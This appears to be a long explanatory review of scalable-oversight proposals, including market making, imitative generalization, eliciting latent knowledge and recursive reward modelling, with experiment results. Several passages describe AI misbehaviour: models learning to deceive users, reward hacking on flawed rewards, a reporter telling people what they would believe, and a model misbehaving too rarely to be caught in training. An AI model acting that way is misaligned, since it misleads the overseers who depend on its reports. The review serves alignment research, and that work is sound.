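The critic's example was adding up a list of numbers when each argument can give the sum of only two. With 1,024 numbers, a debate needs about ten rounds, because the debaters can make claims about half the list and keep halving, as in the prime-counting example, until the judge has a single sum to check. In market making, the person can't accept a claim about half the list because she can't check it, so she would need to see all 1,023 additions.

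The critic placed market making in the complexity class NP, which consists of problems whose answers are easy to check given the right evidence. Debate reaches PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and almost certainly much more.

Hubinger replied that the problem disappears if Adv's arguments can cite M's predictions about other questions, and he changed the algorithm to allow this. The person's rule is then to accept that a list of one number adds up to that number. For a longer list, she listens only to arguments of the form "M thinks the first half adds up to x, M thinks the second half adds up to y, and x + y = z."

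When the task is to add the list 3, 8, 5, 6, M's predictions can settle only once they are right for each single number, because Adv can gain by correcting any error. M must then also be right about pairs, because Adv can point to M's answers for the single numbers. M therefore predicts 11 for 3 + 8 and 11 for 5 + 6. If it predicts 25 for the whole list, Adv cites the two 11s, the person checks that they add up to 22, and M has to change its answer. The same reasoning covers a list of any length, and the person never has to do more than one addition.

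In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger extended this to problems in general. The person checks one step of a computer's work and relies on M for the computer's state just before that step. M's answer depends on the step before it, and so on back to the start, so someone who can check only one step can get the result of an enormously long calculation. The proof assumes that training is perfect, that the person can solve anything a fast program could, and that she can consult the models.

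This initially put market making ahead of amplification. Six days later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger showed that the same method works for amplification and recursive reward modelling. His updated list gives the least that each proposal can achieve under these assumptions. Each class in the table contains the ones above it.

| Class | Problems a computer can solve | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
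| PSPACE | With a reasonable amount of memory | Debate |
| EXP | In a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem | Market making, amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | In that many steps, if it also guesses correctly along the way | Debate in which the debaters can cross-examine each other |
| R | Eventually, however long it takes | Market making and amplification, if messages can contain pointers to stored data |

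### Claims that support each other

The critic accepted Hubinger's argument for sums but not for questions in general, because the argument requires every claim to rest on a smaller one. Suppose M rates both 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2 as true. Adv can use either equation to justify the other, because each follows from the other by correct algebra. If the equations were too long for the person to check, M could settle on both mistakes.

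HCH has the same weakness when sub-questions lead back to themselves. Debate is partly protected because the judge sees a whole line of argument and an opponent can point out that it is circular, but this fails if the circle is longer than the debate.

Hubinger answered that, in theory, the person can always insist on smaller claims for anything a computer can work out. The critic compared this to saying that a person could, in theory, write down a perfect reward. Another commenter thought people would naturally find a plain forward calculation more convincing than a roundabout one, especially if they knew that M was more reliable on simple cases. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to long ones. But they agreed that this is much less natural where no case is obviously simpler, and there the critic has the stronger argument. Few of the questions people most want help with come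 with a ready-made series of smaller ones.

A real M makes mistakes even on sums. If it gets each addition right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 1,023 right is about 36%. An argument that builds on a wrong prediction leads to a wrong total, and training could then penalise M for giving the right total.

### Would the predictions ever settle?

The critic also doubted that M and Adv would reach the equilibrium that the proofs assume. If M gives the right answer from the start and never changes it, Adv gets no reward, so Adv has an incentive to keep M from settling on an answer.

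Suppose a person wants to know how many of 1,000 flipped coins came up heads. Each argument can show her only one coin, and she assumes that half of the coins she hasn't seen are heads, so every coin she sees changes her estimate by 0.5. If there is time for only a few arguments and Adv picks coins at random, M can't predict which ones she will see. Adv's reward is then almost 0.5 in every round, and M never settles on the true number.

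Hubinger replied that such an Adv would not be myopic in his sense, because it would be accounting for how its own habits had shaped M's training. A properly myopic Adv treats M as given. The critic asked how anyone would train a model to do that. Hubinger said that ordinary reinforcement learning on a one-round reward would be a good start but would not guarantee myopia, so he relied on the inspections he had already proposed. The critic guessed that training would fail to reach the truth in the coin example even with unlimited data, and talked about writing a short program to test this.

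A prediction can also stabilize for bad reasons. One commenter imagined a model telling the person to run out of the room, after which she would read nothing that could change her mind. Another asked what would have happened if someone in 1690 had asked such a system whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people still haven't settled. M would have trained only on questions where opinions settle fairly quickly. Hubinger said he couldn't really answer, and guessed that scaling up the methods available when he was writing would produce a model that tried to deceive its users. He defended market making as a good target for training, without claiming to know how to make sure a model learned to aim at it.

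### The first tests

Hubinger called for experiments to check that training makes M better than the original language model at predicting what people think after seeing the relevant arguments.

Four years later, Cameron Holmes built a small version of market making for a course on AI alignment, where it won a prize. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) reported that freely available language models could fill both roles. The notebook left out the training steps, and Holmes acknowledged that it did not evaluate whether the proposal works.

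Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *From Competition to Coordination* (November 2025, revised February 2026). One copy of a model played M and another played Adv. M gave a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. Adv, which was told not to make anything up, then wrote one sentence to move that number as far as possible. The exchange stopped after ten judgments by M, or sooner if M's last three numbers were within 0.2 of each other.

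The questions came from five datasets. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, Scruples has everyday moral dilemmas from online forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge and reasoning. The other two are the commonsense and justice parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between M's first answer and its last for all 16 models.

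| Model | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA | ETHICS commonsense | ETHICS justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.5 | −3.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −1.5 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
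| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.6 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.2 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.7 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.7 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.2 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.7 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 1B | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.7 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 2.6 | −1.6 | 1.7 | 9.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −3.5 | 0.4 |
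| Llama 3 70B | 17.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |

Most of the 80 changes are improvements, but 22 are losses. The large gains are mainly in the Qwen models, and several of the larger models gained little or nothing. Across the five datasets, GPT-4.1 gained an average of 0.8 points, while gpt-oss-120b lost an average of 0.8. Llama 3 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA but an average of only 0.6 on the other four datasets.

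Gho and colleagues think medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones reason poorly and large ones have less room to improve or are overconfident in their first answers. That fits the results for Qwen models up to 32 billion parameters, but the 235-billion version gained more than the 32-billion one. In the Llama family, the largest model gained the most.

One of the sample prompts suggests another reason why strong models might do worse. The question is whether it was wrong to use dishwashing liquid to clean the dishes, and M has answered 0.0, meaning it is certain that this was fine. The prompt tells Adv to raise or lower that number as much as it can. The number can't go lower, so Adv can change it only by arguing for the wrong answer. The more often M is right and certain at the start, the more often Adv can only do harm. In Hubinger's design, M would learn from experience to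 ignore such arguments, but here it had no training.

### How far the experiment was from the proposal

Gho and colleagues prompted already trained models without training them further, so they did not use Hubinger's loss functions. Adv therefore could not learn which arguments fool M, and M could not learn to resist them. The experiment also could not produce the myopia problem, since a model that gets no reward has no incentive to withhold information. They write that they assumed both models would act in good faith and did not explore how the method holds up against deception.

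No person took part in the tests. M judged whether a statement was true or an action was wrong, and the researchers marked its answers against the datasets. In the proposal, M instead predicts a person's final belief, which is supposed to tie the system to human judgment. Because the same model played both roles in the tests, Adv also probably had little information that M lacked.

The comparison with M's own first answer is also weak. A model that gets up to ten tries, with comments along the way, might improve just because it has more time to think. Letting M reconsider the same number of times without Adv would have tested this. Gho and colleagues also write that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they give no debate results and do not explain how they ran the debates.

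The stopping rule was also loose. If M's last three numbers were 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the rule would count the prediction as settled even though M had just gone from no to yes.

Their reference list credits "AI safety via market making" to Cameron Holmes, dated 2020, and the text cites the same entry for Holmes's toy implementation. This merges Hubinger's proposal with a notebook Holmes wrote four years later. The AI Alignment Forum's topic page *Market making (AI safety technique)* lists Hubinger as the post's author. A reader who used citations to work out who had foresight would credit Holmes instead of Hubinger, and would think a working demonstration existed in 2020.

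The topic page is still a stub with three posts, including the proposal itself. It omits Hubinger's posts on complexity classes, so it is an incomplete record of the work that followed.

### Paying only for arguments that help

Market making received more theoretical attention in April 2026, in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026). The paper begins with a problem that arises when buyers pay for information according to its immediate effect. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. The seller knows one fact that would raise her estimate to 40% and another that would then lower it to 20%. If she pays according to how far her estimate has moved from 10%, the seller will withhold the second fact.

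Their solution generalises market making from predicting yes or no to helping with any decision. Copies of one AI system take turns to offer information, each at some cost, until none wants to add more. Let a<sub>n</sub> be what the person would choose after hearing n pieces of information, and let U be how good a choice is for her. The copy that supplied piece n receives:

R<sub>n</sub> = E[U(a<sub>n</sub>) − U(a<sub>n−1</sub>) − cost<sub>n</sub> | everything the copies said]

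So at the end, when the person has all the information, she rewards each piece according to how much it improved her choice. A copy that misled her can end up with a negative reward. In Hubinger's scheme, by contrast, Adv gains from moving M in any direction and never does worse by speaking than by staying silent, which caused the critic's coin problem.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh worked out what happens if every copy plays perfectly. The first copy makes a statement that no later copy can profitably undermine, and the others stay silent. Of all such statements, it picks the one that on its own looks most valuable to the person. The number of copies must have no fixed limit, because a fixed group could work together to collect the largest possible total reward. The possibility that another copy will join and expose them is meant to prevent this.

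But the safe statement may not be the best one. Suppose a patient plans to take an old drug, and the AI knows that a new one is better. A trial supports the new drug, but someone can easily object that many patients dropped out. Showing that the dropouts didn't matter would take a great deal of work. The first copy won't mention the trial, because another copy would refute it and defending it would take too much effort, so the patient stays on the old drug. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an abstract version of this case and call their mechanism imperfect. They hope to prove that the harm can never exceed some measure of the effort needed to defend the right answer.

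This resembles the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate, except that here the misleading argument is the objection. The analysis also assumes ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs. Its accompanying software runs a different mechanism, for buying existing information, so neither shows whether models would learn to behave this way in training.

Under the cohort's rules, market making counts as a proposal that researchers have tried only in weakened form. Holmes and Gho and colleagues ran its central exchange of predictions and arguments, so calling it "untested" would be too strong. But their tests included no training and no prediction of a person's final belief, so the gains in the Qwen models don't count as partial support, nor the losses in gpt-oss-120b as a failure.

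## What was imitative generalization, and has it been tested?

Imitative generalization is a proposal to find human-readable knowledge that explains the training data, so that people can use it to judge new cases. Debate, amplification and market making all help a person reason her way to an answer, but a model's answer may depend on patterns learned from billions of examples that no argument short enough to read could convey.

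Christiano (2020) set out the idea in *Learning the prior*. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes (2021) explained a simpler version that she had worked on with Christiano at OpenAI, and gave it the newer name. She thought it had enough open questions to be "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

### When people can't check the answers

Suppose people train a model to answer questions but can grade only the answers they can check. The model can score well by giving either the true answer or the answer a person would believe. These are the same on every question that people get right, so training rewards both approaches equally, even though they differ on the questions where people most need help.

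*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a detailed review from 2022, explains why Christiano expected a model to learn the wrong habit of giving the answer people would believe. That habit involves only things people can verify, so it may be simpler to learn.

What a model learns from ambiguous data depends on its prior, meaning its assumptions before it gets any data. A neural network's prior is a side effect of its design and training method. Christiano thought this prior was nothing like the judgment of a sensible person who had studied the same data, and he wanted to use that person's prior instead.

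Christiano's example was forecasting. If the records of past events fill a few pages, someone can read them and make forecasts. If there are too many new questions for her to answer, she can answer a random sample, and a model can learn to predict what she would say about the rest. The model then handles only the kind of question it trained on, while she extrapolates from past to future. This fails when the records contain billions of examples, because she can't read them all. Christiano proposed searching for a few pages of background, called z, that would make up for not having read them. These pages might contain rules for extrapolating trends, a few assumptions, and estimates of important quantities.

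### How the search works

A good z is one that people find plausible and that helps them predict the training data. Its score is:

score(z) = log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here prior(z) is how likely a person thinks z is before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability she gives to y, the known answer to question x, if she assumes z is true. The sum runs over all the training examples, and she never has to think about more than one at a time.

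Nobody could ask a person about every z and every example, so Barnes's version trains models to stand in for people:

1. People judge how plausible various z's are, and a model learns to predict their judgments.
2. People judge possible answers to the training questions while taking some z as true, and a model learns to predict those judgments too.
3. A search looks for the z with the highest score. As it moves to new z's, people judge those as well, and both models train again.
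4. People use the winning z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a final model learns to imitate them and answers the rest.

In practice, people would compare two z's or two answers, which is easier than giving a probability.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, with people supplying the beliefs and models reading the evidence. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that the formula picks the single most probable z, although Christiano meant z to express uncertainty as well. For instance, z might give a range of two to three for the number of people each patient infects.

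### A husky on grass

Barnes illustrated the scheme with photos of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but not the names of the breeds. In the training photos, every husky happens to be standing on snow, but in the new photos some are on grass. An ordinary image classifier might learn to label any photo with a lot of white in its lower half as a husky, since this works as well on the training photos as learning what huskies look like.

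The table compares these two rules using invented numbers and natural logarithms. There are 20 photos of huskies on snow, and a person following either rule assigns a 90% probability to the right label for each photo.

| Rule in z | Prior | Log prior | Log likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | −4.61 | −2.11 | −6.71 |
| A photo that is mostly white in its lower half shows a husky | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.82 | −2.11 | −15.92 |

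The data don't favour either rule, so the choice depends on the prior. People then use the first rule to label the new photos and recognise a husky on grass.

However, the prior counts only once, while the likelihood counts every photo. Suppose white ground is easier to spot than a resemblance to a wolf, so that people following the second rule give the right label a 95% chance. That rule then gains about 0.054 on the first with each photo and overtakes it after 171 photos. If the training data also included one husky on grass, and the second rule gave that photo a 1% chance of showing a husky, the rule would lose as much as it gained from 83 snowy photos. So the human prior protects against a false cue that fits the data as well as the truth does, but not against one that fits a large dataset better.

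Imitative generalization scores z only by how well people predict the data when they use it, so an appealing explanation that doesn't help them predict scores badly. A seemingly simpler method is to have a model explain its predictions and to penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but those explanations may have nothing to do with how the model made the predictions.

Barnes admitted that nobody needs this scheme to classify dogs, because people could read a guide to breeds or study the photos. It is meant for subjects where no guide exists and the patterns are too complicated for people to find on their own.

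### When z is too long to read

Christiano saw two main problems with a z of a few pages. Finding it might be much harder than training a network on the data, which would give developers a reason to skip the procedure. Barnes explained that part of the difficulty is that z is text. Training can adjust a network's weights, which are numbers, by tiny amounts in whatever direction improves the result, but it can't adjust text that way. She and Christiano both suggested having people propose versions of z and training a model to imitate their proposals.

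Christiano also worried that a few pages would not be enough. Someone who has read a good summary of a field still does worse than someone who has practised in it for years, and a network trained directly on the data might do better than both. He therefore imagined z as a library. Two models could debate what z implies about a question, quoting only the relevant passages, or a person could consult z through amplification. Because z might be too long to write down, another model would produce any part on request.

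Imitative generalization therefore depends on debate or amplification working. It would also help them, because without z, a debate about a pattern spread over a billion examples would have to go back through the examples every time the question came up.

Barnes doubted that text could capture everything a vision model has learned about images. She thought text would work even less well for protein folding, because people have no intuition for the subject. She suggested instead that z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears. A person could then rely on the ear detector without knowing how it works.

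The notes could be wrong. A network whose snow detector is labeled "husky detector" would do just as well on the training photos. Barnes hoped people would find such a network implausible when they saw that its "husky detector" responded to snow and ignored ears, tail and fur.

This version is close to microscope AI, but imitative generalization searches for something interpretable from the start instead of interpreting a network after training it. OpenAI Microscope is a collection of images showing what the neurons in vision models respond to. Barnes mentioned, as an encouraging sign for both approaches, that the team that built it had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by playing with it.

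About a year after his post, Christiano wrote in a comment that he had largely given up on the enormous library. He now expected z to be about the size of a neural network and to look quite a lot like one. Finding a z that people could reason with seemed really hard to him, and he thought the scheme might in some sense only restate the original problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Barnes saying on a 2021 podcast that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, only what looked like the right direction.

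### Could z contain hidden instructions?

One reader of Christiano's post worried that a long z might include patterns, not much like human writing, that convey facts about the data to the model reading z. Christiano replied that training doesn't reward this model for responding to such patterns, because it is trained only to predict what a person would say after reading z, not to get the underlying data right.

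His reply is convincing if the model imitates a person perfectly. But a real model will mispredict how people would respond to some texts, and a search through millions of z's will tend to find the texts where these mistakes raise the score. Having people judge each new z, as Barnes's third step requires, would correct many of the mistakes, but only if people judge enough z's.

Another reader pointed out that the final model could also misbehave on purpose, too rarely for anyone to notice in training. Suppose it trains on 1,000 human answers, then answers 10,000 questions, and gives a disastrous answer one time in 10,000. It has a 90% chance of getting through training without a disaster and a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme ensures good answers only on average, and that developers would still need some form of adversarial training. But he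 argued that adversarial training doesn't help people who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and that z was meant to give them that ability.

### How plausible is a whole library?

In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger examined a more basic difficulty. To score z, people have to estimate how likely it is that all of z is true, but if z is a library, they can look at only a few statements at a time.

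Suppose z contains 1,000 statements, each with a 99% chance of being true. If the statements are independent, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 23,000. If they all restate one fact, the chance is 99%. The prior depends almost entirely on how the statements are connected, which nobody can see by reading them one at a time.

Irving's example suggests that the statements can't be sorted into small groups with strong connections inside each group and none between groups. Many language models represent sentences as points in a continuous space, so one sentence can be changed gradually into another. A path might start at "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and end at "Ripe tomatoes are usually red", with many sentences in between, each only slightly different from the last. Neighbouring sentences are closely connected and the two ends are unrelated, but the path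 has no natural place to divide one group from the next.

Irving then considered a weaker assumption, that people could work out the probability of the whole from the probabilities of small sets of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses the roll of a four-sided die to show that this isn't true in general. With the claims "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4", any two are both true a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If "it is 2 or 3" replaces the last claim, any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but all three can never be true together. A dishonest debater could therefore show a judge accurate probabilities for every pair and still persuade her that an impossible z was quite likely.

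Shah replied that the scheme would need either a way to block arguments that rely on the assumption in cases where it fails, or a short rebuttal to every such argument, as debate requires. He and Irving agreed that the next step was to learn how the assumption fails, so that people would know how much margin for error to leave.

In his original post, Christiano suggests a partial solution. People could compare two versions of z instead of giving a probability for either. If the versions differed in one sentence, people would have to judge only that change, which would be much easier when the sentence has little to do with the rest of z. This wouldn't help with the die, because whether the last claim is possible depends on both of the others, and in a library the relevant statements could be anywhere.

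*Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether it is time to give up and study the insides of ordinary networks instead. It leaves the question open, partly because the difficulty seems likely to arise wherever people must judge a large body of claims in pieces. Irving agreed in the comments. He saw two ways to make such a system safe. Either judgments about small sets of statements turn out to be accurate enough for the available safety margin, or people find a way to restrict a model to acting on knowledge they can interpret.

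### From readable knowledge to honest answers

By December 2021, Christiano had moved from OpenAI, where he had run the language model alignment team, to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit (Filan, 2021). That month, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addressed the narrower question of how to train a model to report information that it has but people can't see.

They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and the system picks actions that should make the picture look good. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The model must in some sense represent the tampering, because it correctly predicts the misleading picture. The aim is to train an add-on, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

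An honest reporter translates the information inside the model into human terms, while a bad one predicts what a person watching the video would believe. This is the same problem as in *Learning the prior*, because the two reporters give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened.

The research took the form of a game in which one side proposed a training method and the other looked for any imaginable case where it would fail. Using debate or amplification to help people understand more of the world failed this test because a network might pick up knowledge from data far more easily than people could through science, even with AI assistants. Imitative generalization was meant to address this by searching for the changes to people's own picture of the world that best predicted the video, so that people would not have to discover the knowledge themselves.

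But the z that predicts best might describe the vault entirely in terms of atoms and forces, without mentioning diamonds. Someone could use it to predict every pixel of the video and still not know which atoms to count as the diamond, or whether they had left the building. The husky example avoids this problem only because its z is about dogs. Christiano and colleagues compared this to aliens handing us the code of a simulation that contains our universe. We might eventually recognise ourselves in the code, but the researchers wanted a method for finding the right match, and without one their original problem remained unsolved.

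Christiano had come to this problem through imitative generalization. He feared that training could produce a capable model with goals of its own, and he hoped that people could learn what such a model knew without using it. Translating that knowledge then looked like the main obstacle. The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions, and *ELK prize results* described ways a bad reporter could get around some of the new proposals.

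None of this is experimental evidence against imitative generalization. Under the rules of the game, one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method, however unlikely that failure is, and Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that real models mostly use the same concepts as people. They also kept the scheme as part of a rough plan for dealing with models that have their own goals. Their argument shows that a perfect search for z would not guarantee honest answers, but not how often the search would produce a z that people could use.

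### Has anyone run it?

No direct test of imitative generalization appears to exist. Barnes and Christiano described no experiments. A forum copy of Barnes's post lists more than 40 later posts and comments that link to it, the latest from June 2026, and none of their titles mentions a test of the scheme. The closest is a 2021 post about testing whether honesty generalizes, which is about the problem imitative generalization was meant to solve, not the scheme itself.

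Other researchers have done parts of the work for different reasons. In 2022, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues used language models to describe in a sentence how two collections of text differ. One model proposed descriptions after reading a few samples, and another checked them against more of the texts. On 54 tasks, the best system's description was similar to one written by a person 76% of the time, compared with 7% for a smaller version of GPT-3 without extra training or checking.

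This is a search for a readable z that explains data, and it worked quite well. But nobody rated how plausible the candidates were before seeing the data, so nothing would have counted against a false cue that fitted the texts. Nobody used the descriptions to label new cases either, and no model learned to imitate such labels. The right answers were also single sentences that people had already written, while the proposal needs a z that contains things people don't know.

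Weak-to-strong generalization starts from the same problem as imitative generalization but takes the opposite approach. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They measured how much of the gap GPT-4 closed between the weak model's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct labels. If those were 60% and 90%, a result of 75% would close half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap, and nearly 80% when training also reinforced its own confident answers. It closed much less of the gap when predicting which chat responses people would prefer.

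These experiments don't use z. They test whether a network will generalize well from flawed supervision on its own, which Christiano didn't want to rely on. Good results make his scheme less necessary but don't show whether it works. The remaining gap suggests that there is still a problem for his scheme to fix.

The most similar recent work is Biddulph and colleagues' *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a summer 2025 project. Training normally stores what a model learns in its weights. Here, one language model repeatedly rewrote another's written instructions to earn more reward, so whatever it learned had to appear in the text. The researchers chose three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following it. In another, the reward favoured agreeing with a user's delusions only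 when the user tended to trust AI.

The instructions that led to frequent cheating usually described the cheating in plain English. They did so more reliably than models trained in the ordinary way admitted to cheating in their written reasoning. When the researchers had a language model delete those parts of the instructions, cheating fell and performance on the real goal generally improved.

Two results bear on old worries about z. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary training, which fits Barnes's suspicion that some knowledge is hard to put into words. Some innocent-looking phrases also still caused cheating after the edit. For example, telling the model it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the hinted answer more often. Here ordinary English influenced a model in a way that was easy to miss, whereas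 Christiano's reader had worried about patterns that don't look like human writing.

The project still left out most of what makes imitative generalization distinctive. Christiano wanted human judgment of plausibility to guide the search, but the project searched only for maximum reward and checked for objectionable content afterwards, in an edit. The instructions also went to a language model, and no person used them to answer questions, so the results can't show whether people could generalize better with a good z than a network does without one.

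"Untested" is a more likely label for the proposal than "tried only in weakened form". A generous reader might accept the second label because the three experiments resemble the proposal, but resemblance doesn't count under the cohort's rules. None of the three combined a readable z with a human prior or had people apply it to new cases. Calling the proposal untested requires a more thorough search than a list of links, so the entry should stay unclassified until someone has done one. Christiano wrote that if anything like his scheme ever succeeded, "this blog post will be a footnote" and the credit would belong to the researchers who found the version that worked.

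## Did the old proposals lead to the methods credited to them?

Several methods that AI companies use today look like proposals in the cohort. Models criticise other models' work and grade answers against written rules, and one company says it trains its models by amplification. These similarities aren't enough to credit the older proposals. An older proposal may have inspired the current method, but both may also have come from something older, or there may be only a few obvious ways to have one model check another.

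Three checks help separate these cases. Descent means the people who built the method drew on the proposal. Structure means the method contains the part of the proposal that was supposed to make it safe. Prediction means the result its proposers expected occurred.

Suppose an engineer proposes a bridge with a spare cable, so that it will stand even if the main cable snaps. A builder reads the proposal and builds the bridge without the spare cable to save money. The bridge stands for ten years. The builder drew on the proposal, but the bridge's survival is not evidence that spare cables work.

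### Using one assistant to train the next

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, began with the ordinary method of learning a reward from people's feedback. This method fails when people can't judge the result, such as a page of machine code or a change to an ecosystem that will take decades to unfold. Their solution, recursive reward modelling, starts by training an agent on a task that people can judge unaided. That agent then helps people judge the work of a more capable agent, which helps them judge the next, and so on.

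One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. A person then uses their reports to rate the novel. Each helper's job is easier than writing a novel, so people can train the helper agents first.

The plan assumes that a model can learn what people want accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admitted that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, but thought it would hold if the agent also had to explain its answer.

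Their argument for safety works like a proof by induction. People can align the first agent because they can judge its work, and each aligned agent's honest help lets them align the next, so every agent in the series is aligned. Leike and colleagues left open whether small errors would grow from one agent to the next. If each round had a 95% chance of preserving alignment, ten rounds would preserve it only about 60% of the time. The helpers also have to cover every aspect of the task. For example, if none checks a novel for plagiarism, the training doesn't stop the next agent from copying.

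Leike and colleagues described their method as a form of amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. They doubted that imitation could compete for long, since even a perfect imitator is only as good as whoever it imitates. They therefore chose reinforcement learning over imitating people in 2018, before anyone had tried either method on a hard task. This choice made the method more practical but removed the safety advantage that had made imitation attractive.

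### Critiques of summaries and code

The clearest descendants of this plan are models that write critiques. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) named amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as earlier versions of its basic idea. Jan Leike also worked on the paper.

Researchers at OpenAI trained models to imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries. Other people then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. People found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases, 71% and 73%, so the group with critiques was not just accepting more bad criticisms.

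This supports the prediction that AI help improves human evaluation. But the researchers had first tried having people compare answers, as in RLHF, and found that harder to work with. They chose the search for flaws partly because they expected a benefit to be easiest to measure there.

They also asked whether a model can explain the flaws it detects. A model might rate a summary as poor but be unable to point out what is wrong with it. If this gap shrank as models got larger, critiques would reveal a growing share of the flaws that models detect. The researchers found no clear trend in that direction.

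In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), again including Leike, used reinforcement learning instead of imitation to train a model to critique code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques partly by whether they caught the bugs. The resulting model, CriticGPT, also did well on ChatGPT's own mistakes, where contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone.

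The critic also re-examined ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. That comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

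McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the improved ratings. They wrote that the ideal test would compare models trained on ratings given with and without a critic's help. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledged that it might not, because critics could bias all the ratings in the same direction. They called critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling and did not know whether it would work for the remaining steps.

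### What became of the next step

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to use models like CriticGPT in its RLHF process, according to Tom's Guide's *AI is better at fixing itself than with human help*. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had a new code reviewer in wide use that could read a whole codebase and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was unsuitable for deployment. In October 2025, the new reviewer handled more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

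This is a success for AI-assisted oversight, and the reviewer's descent from CriticGPT is easy to establish, because Maja Trębacz worked on both. But the reviewer helps a programmer decide whether to accept a change, while recursive reward modelling helps a person whose ratings train the next model. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code, and that these checks need a different design from the reviewer that programmers see.

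The two uses may still be combined. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that programmers' reactions could supply extra training signals for recursive reward modelling. She also recalled dismissing some of the reviewer's comments on her own code, then finding after investigating for an hour that they were right. Help that takes an hour to check can still be useful, but recursive reward modelling needs checking to stay easy at every level.

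Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested several levels of critique directly. They had 32 people answer multiple-choice questions. Some answered alone, some saw two earlier answers, and others also saw critiques of those answers or critiques of the critiques. The table shows the percentage of mathematics questions they got right. The two columns use different questions, and the ones for the AI's work are harder.

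| What people saw | Answers and critiques by people | Answers and critiques by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 66.3 | 43.8 |
| Two answers | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| Also two critiques | 90.6 | 70.3 |
| Also two critiques of the critiques | 93.8 | 65.6 |

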